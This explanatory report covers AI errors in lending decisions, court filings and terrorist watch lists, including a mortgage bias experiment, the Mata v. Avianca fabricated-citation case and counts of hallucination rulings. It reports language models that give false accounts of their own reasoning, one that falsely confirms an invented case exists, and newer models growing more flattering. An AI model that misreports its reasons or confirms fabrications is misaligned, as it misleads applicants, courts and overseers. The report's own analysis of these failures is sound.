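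All the models in the mortgage experiment date from early 2024 or earlier. Bowen and colleagues' slides for a January 2026 conference report the same results and include no newer models, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would treat these applicants. Claude 3 Opus had a larger approval gap than the less capable Claude 3 Sonnet, so a lender can't assume that more capable models have solved the problem. A lender can test this quite cheaply, since the main experiment took only 6,000 short prompts. It should run the test with its own instructions and data, and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

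### A true fact and a false reason

Before the experiment, Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. The answer was that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics, but its later recommendations contradicted this. A model generates descriptions of how it decides by the same process as its other answers, so they can be wrong in the same way.

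Suppose Rosa applies for a $15,000 car loan. She earns $4,200 a month, spends 31% of it on debt payments, has a credit score of 690 and started her present job eight months ago. A language model recommends refusal. The lender asks for the main reason, and the model writes "short time in current employment". Lenders do refuse people for that reason, and Rosa's file shows eight months, so an employee who checks the refusal letter against the file will find nothing wrong with it.

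The lender then changes one fact at a time. If the applicant has been in the job for five years instead of eight months, the model still recommends refusal. If the applicant has been there for eight months but lives in a richer town, it recommends approval. The refusal therefore depended on the address, not on the reason given in the letter.

The model could do this because it produced the decision before the explanation. It wrote the explanation from the file and its own recommendation to refuse, continuing with the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal. This process doesn't ensure that the explanation matches what caused the decision. The sentence about Rosa's job is therefore a hallucination about the reason for the decision, even though the fact in it is true. Rosa may stay two years in a job she dislikes, apply again and get the same refusal.

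Changing one fact at a time is a useful test, but it can mislead when two facts matter only in combination. Changing either one then reverses the decision, although neither is the whole reason. The lender should also run each version several times, because if the model gives different answers to the same file, an irrelevant change can look decisive.

### Language models as explainers of scoring models

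When a scoring model makes the decision, the lender can check an explanation against the model. Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on 500 LendingClub borrowers, treating each scoring model's ranking of the 24 facts as the correct answer. The ranking came from the products βx for logistic regression and from SHAP for XGBoost.

In the first test, the researchers gave the language models the correct ranking and asked them to reproduce it. Only one of the 3,000 outputs contained an error, in which Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". The true error rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 640, but a program can catch this kind of error by comparing each name with the list of valid ones.

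In the second test, the language models received the borrower's details, the predicted probability of default and what happened to the loan, but no ranking. They had to name the four most important facts. The table shows the average share of their four answers that were correct, first without examples and then with two solved examples.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
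|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 facts at random would get about 17% (4/24) of them right on average. When given no examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than that at explaining the logistic regression. They probably chose facts that people generally associate with credit risk, while the regression relied on others. Even in the best result in the table, about two of the four reasons were wrong.

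The XGBoost results are harder to interpret, because SHAP is only one way of measuring how much each fact contributed to a decision, and another method might rank the facts differently. The logistic regression results don't have this problem, since the contributions in that model are exact.

Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should put a scoring model's reasons into words but should not work out those reasons. A lender following this advice would have the scoring software select the main reasons, the language model draft the letter, and a program or a person check that the letter contains those reasons and no others. The study supports only part of this arrangement because it tested lists of names, not letters. A letter could name the right fact but get its direction wrong, for example by telling an applicant with too many credit cards that she has too few. A lender that lets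 a language model make the decision has no ranked list of reasons to give it, and has to rely on experiments like the one on Rosa's file.

### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, forbids discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to know why. A lender that refuses a completed application must send an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to request them (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*).

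Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues, a lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and adds that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of reasons. According to the regulation's notes on these forms, a lender that ticks the closest item has not met its duty if that item wasn't the factor it used.

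Rosa's letter would fail this standard because her time in the job, though it was in the file, did not lead to the refusal. The stated reason would be inaccurate even if the lender gave it in good faith.

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* that they must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In effect, they could not use such an algorithm to refuse people. A second circular, in 2023, warned against relying on the checklist when it didn't reflect the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the circulars only interpreted the statute and the regulation.

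A change in April 2026 went further by removing the disparate impact test, also called the effects test, from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending policy that was neutral on its face could be unlawful if it harmed one group more and had no legitimate business justification. The CFPB now states that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule had an effective date of 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. As KPMG (2026) summarises it, the CFPB argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and that these words do not refer to a policy's effects.

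The change matters most for the least visible bias in the mortgage experiment. A lender that gives a model the applicant's race and charges Black applicants more is treating people differently because of race, which remains illegal. A lender whose model leads it to charge more in certain cities is using a neutral fact with unequal effects, and under the new rule those effects are not enough for a claim under the Act. Names fall in between. An applicant would have to show that the model treated the name as a sign of race, which is hard to prove because the model's explanation of its reasons may be false.

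According to KPMG, the CFPB notes that the rule does not change disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Mortgage applicants can therefore still bring these claims, but someone refused a credit card or a car loan may be unable to, depending on the state.

Two lawsuits also challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first, and its fellow plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software that tests algorithms for discrimination. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group brought the second on 29 October 2026 (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that lenders still refuse applicants of colour more often regardless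 of income and credit score. Bhutta and colleagues found that risk factors explain most of that difference, so how much discrimination remains is disputed. Neither side's figures come from lending by language models.

Banks also have to consider the risk that a model is wrong. SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued in 2011, asked banks to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers test each one, and monitor the results in use. A bank can do this fairly easily for a scoring model it built. If it rents a language model, it can't inspect the training data, and the supplier may replace the version the bank tested. The bank can still test outputs, as the mortgage researchers did, and can insist on a fixed version in its contract.

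### European limits on automated refusals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still put their case, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

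One way to avoid the rule is to have one company compute the score and another make the decision. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

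The ruling's reasoning matters for language models because it depends on how much a recommendation influences the outcome. If a loan officer follows nearly all of a model's recommendations, the lender will struggle to argue that a person made the decision. The ruling sets no minimum rate of disagreement, and a high rate of agreement proves little by itself, since a careful officer would also accept most of a good model's recommendations. The lender would have a better case if it could show that officers open the file, spend time on it and sometimes change the result for reasons they can state.

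In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the system had used and how, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Rosa's lender ran this kind of comparison, and it would have shown her that her address, not her job, had affected the result.

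These rights come from data-protection law and exist alongside the EU AI Act, which classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

### Why wrong refusals go unnoticed

An American applicant who suspects a mistake can ask for the reasons, ask the lender to reconsider, complain to the CFPB or sue. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the applicant can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors in it. This works well for outdated data, but it can't correct an income figure that a language model misread from a bank statement, because that error is in the lender's own file. American law gives the applicant no general right to see that file or to have a person review the decision, while applicants in Europe can request the personal data a lender holds about them.

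All these remedies require the applicant to suspect that something is wrong. The notice names a factor, but under the CFPB's interpretation the lender need not explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. If the letter gives only "income insufficient" as the reason, someone who earns $4,200 a month cannot tell that the model read $2,400. A simple improvement would be for lenders to print the figures they used next to each reason. Only the applicant both knows the right numbers and has a strong motive to check them.

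Bias is even harder for an applicant to see. Rosa can check a figure in a letter against her payslip, but she can't see what the result would have been if the same application had carried another name. An applicant who accepts a loan at a higher rate usually gets no adverse-action notice, and the higher rate was the only disparity that appeared in all eight models in the mortgage experiment.

The lender doesn't see most of its wrong refusals either. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, approves 800 and refuses 200. Forty of the approved borrowers default, and 120 of the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender's records show the 40 defaults but not that the 120 refusals were mistakes. A model retrained on these records therefore can't learn from the applicants who looked risky but would have repaid. Doctors often lack similar information when a patient doesn't return, but a lender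 causes the gap itself by refusing the loan.

Statistics on real applicants can reveal a pattern of unequal approvals, but only with a large number of applications. Bowen and colleagues calculated that they needed 962 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points in approvals. By the same method, detecting the 1.3-point difference they found for names would take about 6,900 per group, and the groups would have to be otherwise alike. The experiment needed far fewer because it compared each application with an exact copy. A large bank could collect enough real cases, but a small lender could go for years without noticing a difference.

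A second CFPB rule, issued on 1 May 2026, reduced the data that lenders must report on loans to small businesses. According to the CFPB, the rule removed loan prices and the reasons for refusals, which the agency considered an unnecessary burden to report. Outside researchers would need this information to check whether similar businesses get similar treatment and whether the stated reasons fit the decisions.

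A lender can estimate how many good applicants it refuses by approving a small random share of those its model would reject and tracking whether they repay. If it approved 10 of the 200 applicants refused in the example, about six would repay, which would give it a rough idea of the size of its mistake. Some of the ten would default, which costs the lender money and can leave those borrowers with debts they can't pay, so the loans should be small. Running altered copies of old applications through the model costs almost nothing and puts no borrower at risk, but it shows only whether the model treats like cases alike, not whether the people it refused would have repaid.

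## Court submissions: invented citations and the duty to check them

Courts in the United States and Britain generally follow earlier decisions on the same legal question, so lawyers support their arguments by citing those decisions. An American citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the judgment appears, the court and the year. A language model easily learns this form, but the details follow little pattern, so it invents them, as it does with birthdays. Courts have found hallucinated material in more than 2,000 cases, although invented citations should be easy to catch. Anyone can look up most of the judgments that a lawyer cites, and the opposing side has every reason to do so.

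### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Judge Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca*, his June 2023 order penalising Mata's lawyers.

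Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and its answer did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the model made them up. Each request assumed that such cases existed, an assumption much like the false premises that Szelestey and colleagues put into their test questions.

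Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, but nobody withdrew the filing. Castel also searched, failed to find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz and LoDuca sent excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

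One excerpt came from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of a federal appeals court. It named real judges, but its docket number belonged to another case. It opened with a claim over one passenger's death and then turned to a different passenger, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It cited other invented cases and irrelevant real ones.

Before the lawyers sent the excerpts, Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available in two legal databases. That answer could not verify the case because it had no source independent of the model. The lawyers first admitted on 25 May that the cases were fake.

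Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to Mata and to each real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He noted that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca's lawyers raised it. On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim, holding that a bankruptcy could not pause the treaty's deadline. ChatGPT had therefore supplied authorities for a wrong argument, and proper research might have shown Schwartz the error before he filed.

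### Three ways for a citation to be wrong

A citation can name a case that doesn't exist, attach a false quotation to a real case, or misdescribe what a real case decided. The Mata filing and its excerpts contained all three faults, and each fault needs a different check. The table's examples come from three American appeals of 2026: *Whiting v. City of Athens*, as described in LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026); *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a credit report dispute in which Elrod (2026) gave the court's ruling; and the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026).

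| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Berg v. Knox County*, cited in *Whiting* on when a judge should step aside | Look up the name and the citation together |
| The quotation is false | 16 quotations in one brief in *Fletcher* | Search the source for the quoted words |
| The case does not support the claim | *United States v. Washington*, cited in *Farris* as overturning a sentencing increase that the court had upheld | Read the judgment |

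The hardest error to catch is a wrong description of a real case. A search for an invented case finds nothing, or finds a different case at the cited page, and a search for the exact text exposes a false quotation. When a brief misdescribes a real case, the name, page and court are all correct, so someone has to read the judgment, which may be long, and separate what the court decided from what one side argued or a judge remarked in passing.

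A misdescribed case is also hard to distinguish from an ambitious argument. Lawyers are supposed to read old decisions in their clients' favour, and Castel noted that merely getting the law wrong is not punishable under the rule he applied. A judge can reject an invented case in one sentence but may need several paragraphs to explain why a real one doesn't support the lawyer's point.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He corrected the filing by removing the quotation marks, but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. He had to pay $2,500 himself. In *Fletcher*, the court observed that AI errors are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases, and that these errors are harder to recognise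 than fake cases.

### What the number of known cases shows

The most widely used count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out allegations, apart from some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

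The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives an early total, from about the end of May 2025, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the latest. According to Vaquill AI, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October 2026 were American, though Charlotin says American court records are also easier to obtain.

| Date | Cases listed |
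|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Most of the people in these cases have no lawyer. Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed in late January 2026, 30 concerned people representing themselves, 18 concerned lawyers, one a prosecutor and one a judge. Courts gave a warning in 18 of the 50 decisions, sometimes alongside another measure, and ordered a payment in only four.

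The court found at least one invented case in 47 of the 50, but a misdescribed one in only 14. Models may misdescribe cases at least as often as they invent them, because courts may miss more of the misdescriptions. A court that has already found an invented case has little reason to read the real ones closely, and a brief that contains only misdescribed cases may attract no suspicion.

An error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. If the opposing lawyer doesn't check, or the case settles first, the database misses the error. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin's checking software found at least two, along with several misrepresentations.

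Trackers can also overcount. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer couldn't explain the citations but denied that AI had written that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine their source. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case as an AI failure. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases, so its total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

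These totals can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were one million, the 2,334 filings with AI errors would be 0.23% of them. If there were 50 million, they would be 0.005%. The title of an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter*, refers to this difficulty.

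Researchers have solved this problem for scientific papers by checking the references directly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. An equivalent study of courts would take a random sample of filings and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained.

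Charlotin's quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem. The judges in *Fletcher* had written in February that the problem was getting worse. The later figures support Charlotin's view, at least for invented cases, because the number fell while more lawyers were probably using AI.

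The decline may be smaller than it looks. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, they work out to about 610 decisions between 17 May and 10 October. The database grew by 729 cases in that time, so Charlotin was probably still adding older decisions, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise as he adds more. Detected errors could also be falling because misdescribed cases, which courts rarely notice, are replacing invented ones.

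### Research tools that retrieve real judgments

Legal publishers try to prevent invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real judgments for passages relevant to the lawyer's question. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them with links to the sources. An answer that cites only what the search returned can't contain an invented case. But the search may return the wrong judgment, or one that a later court overruled, and the model may misdescribe a judgment even when the search returns the right one.

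Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers, on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites the tools' rates as evidence that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations. Some questions contained deliberate false premises, so the rates in everyday work may have been lower.

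Magesh and colleagues tested the tools in 2024, and models have improved since. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses change over time. The newest models almost never invented references, but they had become more inclined to agree with the user. A lawyer who asks for cases to support a weak argument, as Schwartz did, may now get real cases that are described as more supportive than they are. The Stanford study didn't test legal research tools, so it doesn't show how often the current ones misdescribe a case.

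*Farris* shows that the error still reaches courts. Steven Howe, the defence lawyer, had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw. CoCounsel drafted the appeal brief, and Howe worked on the draft for six hours. Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations were false and the briefs misdescribed two of the cases. In *United States v. Anthony*, for example, the defendant had conceded that he supervised others, but Howe's brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that he did.

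### Thirty citations at 99%

A small error rate per citation becomes a large one per brief. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 30 are right is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the chance of at least one error is about 26%. At 99.9% per citation it falls to 3%. To bring it below 1%, the model would have to get fewer than one citation in about 3,000 wrong, and by the 3/n rule it would take about 9,000 error-free citations to demonstrate that.

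Errors in real briefs often come in groups, because a model that has no real authority to cite for an argument may invent several cases. The filing in *Mata* cited at least six invented cases. If every brief with errors had exactly three, the same 1% error rate would affect only 10% of briefs.

Checking is worthwhile under the cost rule. If every brief with an error drew a single $5,000 fine, the expected fine for an unchecked brief would be about $1,300, or $43 per citation. A lawyer who can reliably confirm each citation for less than that would save money by checking. The real expected fine is lower because courts miss many errors, but the calculation also leaves out the harm to the client.

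### Who pays for the error

Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, used ChatGPT to prepare an appeal against his client's murder conviction. The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 in September 2026 and held him in contempt (Scarcella, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the brief cited testimony from four people who did not exist, two of them described as police officers. It also attributed false testimony to real people and misrepresented two precedents.

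The brief also claimed a real person had testified that the defendant threatened him. That testimony was invented too, so the defendant's own lawyer had put a false threat before the judges who would rule on his conviction. Aarons admitted that he had not verified the brief's facts or law before signing it and had not told his client about the errors. He needed to compare the brief with the trial record, because a database of judgments would not have exposed the invented witnesses.

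In *Farris*, the defendant had pleaded guilty to drug offences and was appealing against a sentencing increase for his role as a leader. He could not afford a lawyer, so the court had appointed Howe to represent him. The judges suspected AI as soon as they saw the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and ordered new briefs from another lawyer. This gave Farris a fair chance to make his argument, but he had to wait longer for a decision while he had a prison sentence to serve.

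Invented citations also make work for the opposing side, which has to look for cases that don't exist. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenging a change to military health cover found fabricated quotations and misdescribed cases in a government lawyer's filing, and the court checked and confirmed his findings. Checking by the opponent is a safeguard only if the opponent has the time and skill to do it. It also fails if neither side verifies its own work, as in a Mississippi dispute in which both sides filed fake citations.

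Errors by judges are more serious, because a court order takes effect before an opponent has checked it. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out false quotations and other mistakes. They later said that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Charlotin's list also includes an Indian judge who relied on four invented cases. The parties could read these decisions and object, but a person without a lawyer might assume a judge's citations are correct.

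Invented citations don't necessarily change who wins. The court in *Fletcher* found 21 fabrications and misrepresentations in the reply brief, but it had already ruled on the main issue in favor of the side that filed it. Judges do their own research, which limits how far a fake case can mislead them. The usual harm is delay, expense and the loss of a better argument the lawyer could have made.

### The duty to verify

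American lawyers already had a duty to check their filings before ChatGPT existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments are based on existing law or a reasonable case for changing it. LoDuca was therefore responsible for the invented cases that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns of an error may not keep defending it.

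The Sixth Circuit made the same point about delegation in *Farris*. Howe could use staff and software to prepare the brief, but he or another lawyer had to supervise the result and check every citation. The judges added that lawyers must know how a tool can produce errors, even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher.

Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rule. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the plan in 2024 after many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. Florida has since changed its rules to require verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. That plainly covers an invented case, but it is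 less clear whether an authority is "accurately cited" when the page number is right and the description is wrong.

A duty to check every citation is easier to enforce than one that applies only when AI was used. In the Nebraska case, the court struck the fictitious citations and the arguments built on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, without having to find out whether AI was involved. The duty also applies to people without lawyers. Kiowa County Press' *Arizona Court of Appeals* reports a ruling that citing a hallucinated case is punishable regardless of intent. The man in that case had no legal training, so the judges ordered him to pay only the legal fees that his fake citations caused.

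Penalties vary widely. The table draws on Charlotin's list, the decisions already described, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) and a report in the Latin Times.

| Who filed the errors | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A man without a lawyer in Florida, who tried to correct them | A recommendation against any penalty |
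| A litigant without a lawyer in California | $500 |
| A lawyer suing Frontier Airlines on her own behalf | $1,000 and a disciplinary referral |
| The lawyer in *Fletcher* | $2,500 |
| Aarons in New Mexico | $5,000, contempt and a disciplinary referral |
| Howe in *Farris* | Removal, no pay for the appeal and a possible disciplinary case |
| A lawyer in Mississippi | More than $20,000 and a course on AI hallucinations |
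| Two law firms suing the insurer State Farm | More than $30,000 |

The amounts lawyers must pay don't rise with the harm to the client. The lawyer in a murder appeal with invented witnesses paid much less than the two firms did for false citations in an insurance dispute. Judges give more weight to the lawyer's honesty afterwards and to the expense for the other side. The lawyer in *Fletcher* first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and admitted using AI only when the court asked directly, and the judges gave her evasiveness as a reason for the fine. This approach encourages lawyers to admit errors quickly but does less to make them check beforehand. A quick correction can also be wrong. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an American campaign group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

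### What software can check and what needs a reader

A program can check in seconds whether a case exists. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers free tools for comparing AI's work with real court records. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends them to lawyers and to people representing themselves. People without a lawyer have the most to gain, because most of the known errors are in their filings and they often can't pay for a commercial database.

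The program has to check that the name, court, year and page all belong to the same case. The fake *Varghese* opinion cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, the name of a real Supreme Court decision, but gave a page from a different court's ruling in an unrelated case. A search by name alone or by page alone would have found a real case.

A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, because some judgments are unpublished or missing from the database. Schwartz used this to explain away his failure to find *Varghese*. It is safer to leave a case out until someone has obtained the full judgment from a source other than the model.

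Software can also search a judgment for quoted words and a trial transcript for witnesses' names. These searches would probably have caught the false quotations in *Farris* and the four invented witnesses in New Mexico. They would have had more trouble with testimony falsely attributed to real witnesses, because those names could appear in the transcript even though the testimony was different. A person would have to compare what each witness said with what the brief reported.

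Someone also needs to read each judgment to check that it supports the argument. A second language model can save time by finding the relevant passage and flagging doubtful descriptions, but it too can misread the judgment. A lawyer who sees a tick beside all 30 citations may also stop reading. This is an example of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even against the evidence before them. A checking tool should therefore display "case found" instead of "verified", and show the passage from the judgment next to the sentence that relies on it.

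## Terrorist watch lists: rare threats, secret evidence and weak appeal

Avianca's lawyers exposed the invented cases in *Mata* because they could read the brief and look up every judgment it cited. A person nominated for a terrorist watch list sees neither the nomination nor the evidence, and usually never learns of the decision. Only the government can check the facts, and it did so poorly long before anyone used a language model.

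### From a nomination to the airport

The United States created a single watch list after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is now called the Terrorist Screening Dataset, and the Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, maintains it. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, published in August 2025, describes how a name gets onto the list:

1. An intelligence or law enforcement agency nominates a person.
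2. In cases of international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center handles the nomination and keeps the evidence in a classified database called TIDE. In purely domestic cases only the FBI can nominate, and it goes straight to the next step.
3. The Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects the nomination.
4. The Center exports the accepted names to the agencies that screen air passengers, visa applicants and people at the border. Local police also use the list when they stop drivers.

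The usual standard is reasonable suspicion, which is far weaker than proof. The agency must know or reasonably suspect that the person is engaging in terrorism, has done so, intends to, or is helping others do so. In January 2025 a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, published a report on the list. Just Security's article about the report, *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, points out that nominators need only think someone might meet the criteria, even if the person probably doesn't. They may also count religion or ethnicity against the person, as long as it is not the only reason for the nomination.

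The consequences depend on which part of the list a person is on. The examples in the table are for Americans, which here includes permanent residents.

| Part of the list | Who is on it | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who threaten aircraft, the US homeland or American facilities abroad, or who are capable of violent terrorism | They may not board any flight to, from or over the United States |
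| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | Suspects who meet the usual standard; the Selectee List has further, secret criteria | Extra airport searches, and possibly an air marshal on the flight |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Suspects who meet only the usual standard | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | Associates of suspects who do not meet the standard themselves | Loss of faster airport screening, closer immigration checks |

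The list contains names, birth dates, fingerprints and photographs, while the evidence stays with the intelligence agencies and the FBI. A police officer who stops a listed driver receives a notice to approach with caution and call the Center. The officer therefore cannot tell whether the evidence is weak or concerns someone else.

### One million people or two

Published figures for the size of the list differ widely, partly because they come from different years.

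| Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | about 120,000 people | CBS News |
| December 2008 | 1.1 million names | ACLU |
| 2017 | 1.16 million people | CBS News |
| End of 2023 | about 2 million people | CBS News |
| January 2025 | more than 1 million people, including about 6,000 Americans | Oversight Board |

The 2008 figure, from ACLU's *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*, is a count of names, and one person can have several. Part of the apparent fall after 2023 may be real. CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023) reports that the FBI had begun to require more identifying information and planned to remove people whose files contained too little information. According to Just Security, agencies applied a new identification requirement to the whole list in 2024. The methods behind the two counts may also differ.

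The meaning of "terrorist" has changed too. In *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, Giaritelli (2026) reports that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, mainly because the government had designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people were planning attacks.

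### Errors that predate AI

In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on the FBI's nominations to the terrorist watch list. The auditors reviewed 68,669 identities and found 24,000 of them, or 35%, out of date. One person stayed on the list for almost five years after the case was resolved, two listed people were dead, and more than 50,000 records included no reason for the listing. Stale and incomplete records like these are a different fault from hallucination. The audit covered the FBI's records, not a random sample of the whole list, so its figures don't support the conclusion of the ACLU, a civil liberties group, that hundreds of thousands of people were being wrongly identified as terrorists.

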